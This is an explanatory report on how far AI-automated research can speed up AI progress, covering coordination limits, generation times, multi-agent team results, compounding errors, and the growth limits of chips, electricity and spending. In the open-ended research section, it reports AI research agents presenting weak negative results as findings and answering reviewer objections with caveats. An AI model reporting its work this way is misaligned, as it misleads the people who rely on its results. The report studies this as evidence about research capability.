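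Once AI does all the research, progress depends on how fast this ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual models are right. If it rises somewhat more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but more gradually. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't make it keep rising.

In the idea production function, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling A doubles research effort, and each 1% rise in A raises the ceiling by θ%. When the ceiling is the tighter limit, A grows at a rate proportional to A^(θλ − β). Progress then accelerates only if θ × r is above 1, whereas without the ceiling r only has to be above 1. If r were 1.5, θ would have to be above two thirds.

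Nobody has measured θ, and the historical estimates of r are little help in estimating it. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually limited technological progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them did, so the data come from a period when the ceiling rarely mattered.

AI researchers might be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge, so they need no training period, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. Copies of one model also tend to share the same biases, so a thousand of them may miss the same idea. Developers may be able to make the copies more varied. Each copy can also become more intelligent, which speeds up research without adding more copies.

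Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling by giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for the same length of time. Fixing the time helps separate the effect of crowding from that of discoveries getting harder.

### The time between rounds of research

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Oxford researcher Toby Ord examines the length of each round in which an AI system helps to build a better one. He calls this length the generation time. Most models of automated research treat improvement as continuous, which amounts to assuming that rounds take no time.

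An example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why this matters. Suppose AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. On paper, the speed becomes infinite after four years. If every doubling took at least a month, the speed would stay finite, because only a finite number of doublings would fit into any finite period.

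Ord proves that growth of this kind can reach infinity at a finite date only if rounds of improvement shorten towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit before that date. The size of each round's improvement matters much less, as long as the improvements add up without limit. He thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can get arbitrarily short. An agent can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but designing a better pre-training process takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The faster kinds of redesign change only a small part of what makes an AI system good, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the slower ones also advanced.

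A minimum round length still allows very fast progress. If each round multiplies A by 1.5, annual growth is as follows:

| Length of a round | Growth of A per year |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.3 times |
| 3 months | 5.1 times |
| 1 month | 130 times |

Three-month rounds would give a growth rate within the range of current estimates for A, while one-month rounds would give a rate far above it. The table uses the same gain for every round, but the gain could shrink or grow. Shorter rounds may bring smaller gains because they leave less time for experiments. But if better AI makes each round's gain larger, progress accelerates even when the length of a round is fixed.

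Forecasting therefore requires knowing how short the rounds can get, but outsiders don't know how long they are now. Ord suggests that governments require developers to report generation times, especially for pre-training and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

### What large numbers of agents have achieved

In October 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam compared experiments on teams of AI agents with the assumptions in models of automated research. He concluded that teams can solve many problems faster than a single agent but add much less on hard ones. In the larger teams the gains looked logarithmic or weaker, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents brought no more gain than the one before.

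Chan and colleagues, by contrast, use a λ of 1.40, the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates. Taken literally, that value would make 100 researchers roughly 600 times as productive as one, and a billion researchers more than a trillion times as productive.

Naam compares the two at 100 agents and then extrapolates to a billion, which is a very long way to extend a curve. If the first doubling of agents raises output by 7%, a power law gives 1.6 times the original output at 100 agents and 7.6 times at a billion. A logarithmic curve gives 1.5 times and 3.1 times. A noisy experiment with 100 agents could easily fail to distinguish the two curves, so it can't show what a billion agents would do. But both figures for a billion agents are so far below a trillion that the choice of curve hardly affects Naam's criticism of the models.

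A more serious problem is that the two sides measure different things. Naam looks at how well teams solve hard problems, while the models depend on how fast research proceeds, and these could follow quite different curves. Ord points out that chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially, because the usual rating scale is a logarithm of those odds. A logarithmic gain in test scores could likewise go with a larger gain in research output. And if a team completes the same experiments in a tenth of the time, research speeds up even if the team can't solve anything a single agent couldn't.

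The curves may also change. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) noted that many multi-agent systems relied on elaborate prompts, and expected that to change. Agents that have practiced working together might duplicate less of each other's work. Naam says there is less experimental data than he would like and he will update his conclusions.

In the best-known example of a large team, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Around 10,000 agents worked at once during an 88-hour run, for a total of up to 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work for one agent. If the result is correct, large teams can contribute to extremely hard problems. But as Naam says, the number of agents doesn't show what the additional ones contributed, and nobody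 outside OpenAI knows whether 1,000 would have done as well.

Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that a billion copies of a current model would speed up research anywhere near a trillionfold, but it doesn't show what the limit is for later models.

### Errors that compound

Long tasks are also difficult for a single agent. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

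| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same reliability. A small improvement per step can therefore cause a large rise in METR's time horizon. Ord likens this measure to the mean time between failures that engineers use for machines. He adds that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in METR's test, and that the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

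The arithmetic assumes that every error is fatal and that errors are independent. Neither assumption holds if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes in time, its rate of fatal errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Agents can often do this in programming, where tests can expose a bug within seconds.

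Mistakes are harder to correct when they show up late. Someone who chooses unsuitable data at the start of a project may carry out every later step correctly and still have to throw the work away. If the first sign of trouble comes at the end of a three-month training run, each correction takes another three months. Having a second copy of the same model check the work also helps less if both copies share the mistaken assumption.

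### Tasks whose results arrive late

Reasoning training needs the results of many attempts, so it slows down when each attempt takes a long time. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 attempts at a time. With one-hour tasks, it gets 24,000 results in a day. With three-month projects, it has to wait three months for its first 1,000 results. More chips would increase the number of results, but wouldn't shorten the wait.

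Existing data can't easily fill the gap. Chan and colleagues cite projections that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. They also expect people to struggle to provide useful examples for systems that outperform them. AI research is in a better position because agents can quickly test many changes to their own software, but progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower, more expensive experiments.

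Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a dispute about how much this matters. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that research involves many skills that people learn only through experience, such as designing experiments or running large computing clusters. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC recorded and narrated their work, he thinks developers would need months of recordings to begin, and the first attempt to train on them would fail. He expects such difficulties to add several years to the process.

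Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, reports a similar shortage now. Expert attackers have to design the tasks in his environments for teaching models to resist attacks, and few are available to hire.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought is more optimistic. He argues that much more efficient learning must be possible, because people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI systems need. A person can learn to drive a car, for example, with perhaps 20 hours of practice. Davidson expects automated researchers to find such a method soon, and thinks a system that had efficiently learned several digital professions would need little human data to learn another.

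Davidson argues convincingly that efficient learning is possible, but his argument is much less convincing about when someone will find a way to do it. Human learning shows that a better method exists, but not how to build it. Reed also suspects that automated researchers will be worst at inventing new approaches to learning, in which case they would need a better way to learn before they could invent one.

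Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. A model that learns to plan, test and revise over an hour may be able to do the same over a week. The growth in the length of tasks that models can complete suggests that skills do carry over at least to some extent, but this growth has mostly happened on software tasks, where an agent can get feedback along the way.

### Open-ended research

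Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that no program could score. They took the questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the data in a table differ from what a model expects.

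For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, including a 24-hour extension, with $3,000 for model use and separate credits for experiments. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had managed the engineering well, including hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck on technical errors. But the agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were disappointing, and presented weak negative results as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

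Neither agent ran short of money, and both used less than half of their model budget and finished their original drafts before the deadline. The experiment is therefore better evidence of poor judgement than of unavoidable delay.

It also shows that noticing errors is not enough. The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such reviews as a training signal, which would partly solve the problem of late results. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything.

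Two questions are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw most of the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't fully explain them. They haven't yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5. They also don't know how much of the research at leading companies is open-ended and how much aims to improve a clear measure. If most of it aims to improve a clear measure, the failures matter less for the pace of AI progress.

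In OpenAI's internal records, over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed human intervention, Help Net Security reported in September 2026. A success rate that includes such tasks overstates what the agents can do alone. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

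Naam also cites OpenAI figures showing that, per researcher, the company used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If tokens were the only input, the number of experiments would be rising with roughly the tenth root of the number of tokens, and doubling the experiments would take about 1,000 times as many tokens. But experiments also need chips and time, and some of the tokens may have gone into designing better experiments or into other work. The figures show that agent activity is a poor measure of research output, though they don't measure how much the quality of the research improved.

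### How far results from checkable problems carry over

The AI time horizons that METR measures have grown from minutes to many hours within a few years, and Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The open-ended studies are consistent with that growth, but they suggest that a system's time horizon is shorter on research where nobody can quickly check the answer than on software tasks.

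Mathematics offers stronger evidence that AI systems can solve problems that have taken people a very long time. Mathematicians had tried for generations to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, so if OpenAI's solution is correct, it is hard to argue that errors must overwhelm any long chain of reasoning. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge also believes that he has proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, though nobody had verified the proof when the article appeared.

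But mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments. An agent can often check a step as soon as it has written it, and if it writes the proof in a formal language, a program can check all of it. So a mathematics problem can be extremely hard without involving the kind of delay that adding researchers can't shorten. The mathematics results are good evidence about long reasoning, but almost no evidence about work in which the answer depends on a three-month training run.

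AI research falls in between. An agent can find out in minutes whether a change to the code makes a small model train faster, and the mathematics results are encouraging for this kind of work. But researchers may not know whether the same change helps a model thousands of times larger until someone trains one. They can avoid much of this wait if small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones, but many of the biggest past gains in efficiency seem to have appeared only at large scale.

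## How long computing power for AI can keep growing

If many of the biggest gains in efficiency appear only in large training runs, AI progress depends heavily on how much larger those runs can get. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times. The largest training run of publicly known size, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 calculations.

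Ten more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply that figure by almost ten million, which is hardly plausible. Some sources of this growth will run out much sooner than others, so looking at each one separately makes it easier to judge when growth will slow.

### What makes a training run bigger

The compute in a training run is the product of four factors:

T = value of the developer's chips × computation per dollar × share of the chips given to the run × length of the run

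*Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on an online forum, estimates some of these factors from the clusters of chips behind leading models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 chips in 2022. The leading models of 2024 needed about 100,000 faster chips, and a site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 even faster ones in 2026. A training cluster's computing power therefore rises about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. The cost of a cluster rises from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026, or about 2.35-fold a year. Most of the remaining growth in computing power comes from cheaper computation.

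Longer runs add another 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying 3.55 by 1.4 gives almost exactly the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measured.

| Factor | Recent growth per year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the chips used in a run | about 2.4 times | Money, and how fast companies can build |
| Computation per dollar | 1.35 to 1.4 times | Engineering and, eventually, physics |
| Length of the run | 1.4 times | Waiting for better methods beats running for longer |

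The first row combines two of the four factors, the total value of a developer's chips and the share of those chips used for one training run. That share can't exceed 100%, and the length of a run is also limited. Spending can grow for decades, but once it is a large part of the world economy, it can't grow much faster than the economy. Only computation per dollar might keep growing at its present rate for decades.

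### How long a run should last

Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 that developers would stop lengthening their training runs by around 2027. They looked at 38 leading language models and found that training time had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. They credit longer runs with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, although a 1.4-fold yearly increase accounts for only about a fifth of fivefold yearly growth.

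A developer with a fixed release date has to choose between a long run that starts now and a shorter one that starts later, with better methods and chips. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves effective compute proportional to:

L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Emberson and Edelman assume that A triples each year and that computation per dollar grows 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Their 90% intervals are 6.1 to 14.2 months for the length and August 2025 to September 2029 for the date when runs reach the limit.

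The faster algorithms improve, the shorter the best length for a training run. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimated for the whole training process, the best length is only 4.6 months, and developers may have reached it already. If that growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the best length would rise to 17 months, and the longer runs would partly offset the slowdown.

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* criticises the theory behind this estimate. Past training runs have stayed within all of the theory's upper bounds on length except the shortest, but the paper finds that they don't support the theory's account of how researchers choose a run's length. It also argues that two of the theory's assumptions are false.

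A more practical reason to keep runs short is that a model still needs work after pre-training. In a 2025 podcast about AI in 2040 with Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, Edelman says a company doesn't want to wait six months before it can start fine-tuning a model for customers. She thinks runs of three to six months are reasonable, and expects growth in training compute to fall from fivefold a year to between 2.5-fold and threefold once runs stop getting longer.

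### How many chips one run can use

Developers could make up for this by giving each training run more of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a leading run uses about 2.5% of installed AI computing capacity while it is operating, so that share could grow at most about 40-fold.

The report projected that installed AI computing capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year. For training compute to keep growing 4.5-fold a year without longer runs, the share of that capacity used by a single run would have to nearly double every year. After about five and a half years, one run would occupy every AI chip in the world. The practical limit would come much earlier, because companies also need chips to serve customers and test ideas.

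OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could still get more computing power from chips that already exist. Epoch AI estimates that together they had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents operating at the end of 2025. (An H100 equivalent is as much computing power as one of Nvidia's H100 chips.) They could rent more of the rest, and they could use more of the chips they have. Edelman says xAI trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when its cluster held between 100,000 and 200,000.

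If growth in the supply of chips slows, developers could keep the largest training run growing quickly for a few years by giving it a larger share of the chips. In the longer term, its growth depends on how fast the stock of chips can grow.

### How fast the stock of chips is growing

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT had just set off a rush for chips. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

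Epoch AI's *AI chips* (November 2026) reports that total capacity, as opposed to new sales, grew 2.6-fold in a year, down from the 3.3-fold growth Epoch AI had reported earlier in 2026. Both rates are far below the earlier fivefold growth in training compute, which could have continued only through longer runs or a larger share of the chips.

Computing power at the largest data centres has grown faster than the total. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

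### Chips and memory

A finished AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Factories join them in a step called advanced packaging. Memory and packaging, rather than logic dies, limited production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The supply of logic dies could become the next constraint. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimated in 2025 that AI chips took up only 5% to 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, which makes most AI chips. AI companies could therefore expand by taking over capacity used for other products. Once that capacity runs out, they need new factories. Another commenter expected this around 2028 but gave no exact numbers.

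So far supply has responded quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the amount in the second quarter. By comparison, TSMC made 1 to 2 million H100s in all of 2024. Most of Broadcom's increase came from shipping about 65% more chips, and the rest came from a shift to more powerful ones.

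### Electricity and local opposition

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (July 2026). The power used by OpenAI's chips rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later, according to company disclosures cited in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts.

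In the short term, getting enough electricity to a particular site is a bigger problem than generating enough worldwide. The largest US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and a new data centre also needs a connection to the grid. Developers can partly get around this by spreading a training run over several sites, which *AI in 2030* describes as likely. The record capacity for a single site also kept doubling every seven months until at least mid-2026, so electricity shortages had not yet stopped the biggest projects, although they may have delayed others.

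In the longer term, growth depends on how much electricity the world generates. *AI in 2030* projects that AI's electricity use will grow 1.6-fold a year and reach 1.2% of world demand by 2030, though elsewhere it allows for more than 2%. If use kept growing at that rate, it would pass 10% of the 2030 world demand around 2034 and equal all of it around 2039. Growth in AI's electricity use must therefore slow a lot during the 2030s unless the world builds power stations far faster than it does now. More efficient chips would let compute grow faster than electricity use, but the 1.6-fold figure already allows for some efficiency gains.

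Local opposition is growing too. Cunningham and colleagues, citing The Economist, report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because residents opposed them. Over three years, cancelled projects totalled $85 billion. That is about 12% of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026 alone, and a company that loses one site can often build at another, so opposition seems more likely to delay construction than to limit how much gets built. It could matter more if it led to state or national restrictions, which would leave companies fewer places to build.

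### Why bigger projects take longer

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in computing power would slow even if money and electricity remained available, because each expansion takes longer to build than the one before.

The argument starts from the fact that nobody knows how profitable AI would be with a thousand times as much compute. Overestimating the returns at that scale could cost investors trillions of dollars, so they prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see what each step earns before paying for the next. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

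The lead time, from planning a project to using the resulting model, rises with the size of the step:

| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
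| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

If investors wait for each tenfold step to pay off before funding the next, growth slows as the steps get longer. One-year steps allow tenfold growth a year, two-year steps 3.2-fold, and five-year steps 1.6-fold.

Epoch AI estimated how longer lead times would slow the growth of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, and that the accumulated delays would push the date to around 2035. The value of OpenAI's compute would then grow about 1.5-fold a year on average.

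The size of the effect is uncertain. The same essay also gives the added lead time as eight months and says four is plausible. Companies can build a large data centre in phases or apply for permits before they have the money. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, when one to two years is more typical. But Meta's Hyperion site was due to take four to five years.

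Investors have also been less cautious than the argument assumes. The largest technology companies have raised their spending before OpenAI's or Anthropic's earlier investments could have paid for themselves. Growing revenue may have convinced them to invest more before the previous projects were finished. But the longest delays in the table are still to come, because they apply when AI needs new chip factories, not just a larger share of what existing ones produce.

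### Who pays

After reporting first-quarter results, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were planning about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (July 2026).

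If spending rises 77% and computation per dollar rises 40%, the same companies can buy about 2.5 times as much computing power as the year before, which matches the growth in chips that Epoch AI observes. The match is partly luck, because capital spending also covers buildings and ordinary cloud servers. But it suggests that most of the growth in computing power now comes from higher spending, and a financial limit would stop that part of the growth.

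Until recently the companies could pay for all this out of the cash their businesses produced. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter that year. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep increasing their spending. Very profitable companies can borrow a great deal, so this isn't a hard limit, but it gives lenders and shareholders more say over how long the growth lasts.

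The revenue meant to justify the spending is also growing fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). Unnamed sources told Axios that it was near $70 billion by late September 2026 (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). An anonymous source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue was at a similar level at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026).

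Together that is about $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $725 billion. The comparison is rough, because the four companies also sell computing to other customers and use AI in their own products. But if they kept spending $725 billion every year, they would eventually have to write off that much equipment each year, however long it lasts. To make a profit on the equipment, they would then need more than $725 billion a year in extra revenue from it.

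If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled every year, it would reach $725 billion in about a year and a half. Edelman's rule of thumb is that investors will put in around ten times a field's current revenue. By that rule, $135 billion of revenue could support more than $1 trillion of investment, so funding doesn't yet limit the growth of computing power. That could change quickly if revenue growth slowed, because investors are basing their decisions on the revenue they expect.

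### A ceiling on spending

The four companies' capital spending can't grow 77% a year for long, because it would soon exceed the world's entire output. Slower growth would delay that point. The table shows the first year in which their spending would exceed a given share of world output, assumed to be $120 trillion a year.

| Growth of spending per year | 2% of output | 5% of output | 10% of output |
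|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 50% | 2029 | 2032 | 2033 |
| 25% | 2032 | 2036 | 2039 |

Raising or lowering the $120 trillion figure for world output by $10 trillion moves none of the dates by more than a year. The growth rate of spending matters far more. At 77% a year, spending passes 10% of output in 2031, but at 25% it takes until around the end of 2038.

The 10% threshold is arbitrary. Investors might stop well before it if returns were poor, or go far beyond it if AI could do most of the world's work. GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, implies that the best amount to invest in AI today would be $25 trillion, about a fifth of world output. Epoch AI calls that prediction dubious, mainly because the returns are too uncertain for anyone to commit so much at once.

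The calculation also holds world output constant. If output grew 3% a year, the date for 25% growth would be later, around 2040, while the date for 77% growth would hardly change. Counting spending by other companies and governments would make the dates earlier, and leaving out capital spending unrelated to AI would make them later.

### What cheaper computation can add

Compute keeps growing even after spending levels off, because the same money buys more computation each year. *Slowdown After 2028* puts this growth at 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute would take about seven years, whereas it takes less than a year and a half at fivefold annual growth.

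A ceiling on spending would take a few years to have its full effect on the stock of chips. Suppose the stock is growing 2.5-fold a year when annual spending levels off, and companies don't retire old chips. The stock still grows 2.1-fold in the first year, because companies keep buying at the high rate they had reached. Growth then falls to 1.7-fold, 1.6-fold and 1.5-fold over the next three years, and approaches 1.4-fold after that.

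*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training clusters will become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028. If growth then slows to 40% a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. One commenter thought this too pessimistic. He expected chip production to keep growing 30% a year and each chip's performance to improve 20% a year. Together, these would increase computing power by 56% a year, and the 2,000-fold increase would be complete by about 2045.

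Another possible gain would come from cutting the large profit margins in chip prices. This might reduce the cost of a training cluster by as much as 60%, but companies can only do it once, and the gain equals less than three years of growth at 1.4-fold a year.

Even growth of 1.4-fold a year depends on engineers continuing to improve chips. Transistors can't become smaller than a few atoms, and every calculation on an ordinary chip turns some energy into heat. For the projection to 2050 to hold, computation per dollar must improve about another 2,000-fold. If conventional chips can improve only another hundredfold, growth of 1.4-fold a year would reach that limit in about 14 years.

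Physics sets a minimum on the energy and space a calculation needs, but it limits the price less directly. After chip designs stopped improving, factories could keep making the same chips more cheaply, or chips could do simpler, less precise calculations where AI models still work well enough with them. But if spending reached its ceiling in the early 2030s and chip designs stopped improving in the 2040s, computing power would be growing very slowly by mid-century.

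### Whether AI could lift the ceiling

People often reply that AI will speed up economic growth, so companies can keep increasing their spending. Sevilla thinks AI that can do every cognitive task could raise economic growth to 10% a year, and he guesses such AI might arrive around 2034. Edelman expects at least 30% a year if AI can do all jobs, including physical ones.

The effect on compute depends on how growth in output compares with the growth that AI spending has had until now. If AI takes a fixed share of world output and computation per dollar keeps rising 1.4-fold a year, the computing power companies buy each year grows as follows:

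| Growth of world output per year | Growth of computing power bought each year |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 1.5 times |
| 30% | 1.8 times |

Even if the economy grew 30% a year, far faster than any large economy has grown for long, computing power wouldn't grow 2.5-fold a year, as it has in recent years, unless computation per dollar grew 1.9-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold. AI might well speed up chip design, and robots might build factories and power plants faster, which would also shorten lead times. But to prevent a slowdown in the growth of computing power, the economy and computation per dollar would both have to start growing faster before spending reached its ceiling or soon after, and it is still unclear whether AI can bring about either change.

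A faster-growing economy would also let spending rise for longer before it reached a given share of output. If world output stayed constant until 2030 and then grew 10% a year, spending that grew 25% a year would reach 10% of output around 2045 instead of 2039. Spending that grew 77% a year would reach that share in 2031 either way. Whether AI raises output enough to keep the cycle going depends on automation as well as computing power.

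### When growth might slow

Most published estimates have growth in computing power starting to slow in the late 2020s or early 2030s. OpenAI's spending projections, which Whitfill and colleagues converted into compute, follow the historical trend until about 2028 and then rise more slowly. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that the current pace will end between 2027 and 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. It estimates that maintaining the pace would require a single training cluster to cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, and describes the 2028 figure as barely plausible and the 2030 figure as implausible without such a success.

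Sevilla and Edelman think scaling can continue until about 2030, though more slowly than before, with the largest training run using around 10^29 calculations. After that, they think expansion could take much longer and growth could slow sharply, or AI could automate enough work to speed up the economy and pay for more compute.

Compute would stop growing at the end of the 2030s if spending on it grew 25% a year until it reached 10% of world output. Neither number is a forecast, and none of these writers expects growth to stop then. If spending grew faster, it would reach that limit in the early 2030s, so a faster build-out now implies an earlier slowdown unless the economy also speeds up.

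Events since 2025 have mostly exceeded the projections in *AI in 2030*:

| Quantity | Projected growth per year | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Installed AI computing capacity | 2.3 times | 2.6 times in a year |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 3 times | OpenAI's may have more than tripled in under a year |
| Training compute of the largest models | 4 to 5 times | Unknown |

*AI in 2030* also projected that the cluster behind a leading model would cost about $200 billion by 2030. The New Carlisle site has already cost about $35 billion, so the cost of the largest site would need to rise only about 1.5-fold a year to reach that. Companies have therefore had little trouble keeping up with the projected spending so far. A slowdown before 2028 would probably require a shock, such as a sudden loss of investor confidence.

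If the compute used in the largest training runs had kept growing on trend after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached at least 2 × 10^27 calculations by mid-2026. Enough chips exist for such a run, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone has done one. As GPT-5 showed, a company may still choose a smaller run when it has far more chips than before. Growth in training compute may therefore already have slowed for reasons other than a shortage of chips, money or power.

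## How much AI research depends on computing power

Slower growth in computing power would slow the search for better algorithms less if people and AI systems could make discoveries without more or larger experiments.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Final training runs took about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The share was small at all three companies even though OpenAI spent far more than the others, about $5 billion in a year compared with $216 million at Z.ai and $141 million at MiniMax.

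MiniMax's share is particularly uncertain, because Denain and Wu had to guess the cost of one of its video models, which makes up about 40% of the total for its final runs. Leaving out that family of models lowers the share to 12%. That figure is too low, because they could not also leave out the experiments behind those models.

Epoch AI notes that copying the leading companies has not removed the need for experiments at MiniMax or Z.ai. Followers might still need fewer experiments than the leaders, since they can copy what has already worked. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not.

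OpenAI's 2024 figures are already old. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's stock-market filing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. At least 66% of that went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The filing does not separate experiments from final training runs.

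By these figures, companies have little compute they could move into research. If Anthropic had stopped serving customers altogether, its research compute would have risen by at most about 50%. That equals less than six months of growth at 2.5-fold a year, and a company can make that shift only once.

Spending also indicates how much compute matters. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company minimises its costs, using 1% more of an input raises research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the rest is compute, 1% more compute raises research effort by about 0.67%.

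But this holds only for small changes. A restaurant may spend equal amounts on cooks and ingredients, but ten times as many cooks can't make ten times as many meals from the same ingredients.

### Replacing experiments with labour

Economists often describe larger changes with a constant-elasticity production function. It combines experimental compute (E) and labour (L) into research effort (R):

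R = [w × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

All three quantities start at 1, and w is compute's share of spending at the start. The elasticity of substitution is σ. If σ is 2 and compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, the company will use 2% more compute per worker. When σ is 1, the formula simplifies to E^w × L^(1−w).

Suppose that w is two thirds and that compute stays fixed while labour grows. Research effort then rises as follows:

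| Substitution | Labour doubles | Labour rises 10-fold | Labour rises 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (σ = 2) | 1.3 times | 3.0 times | 126 times |
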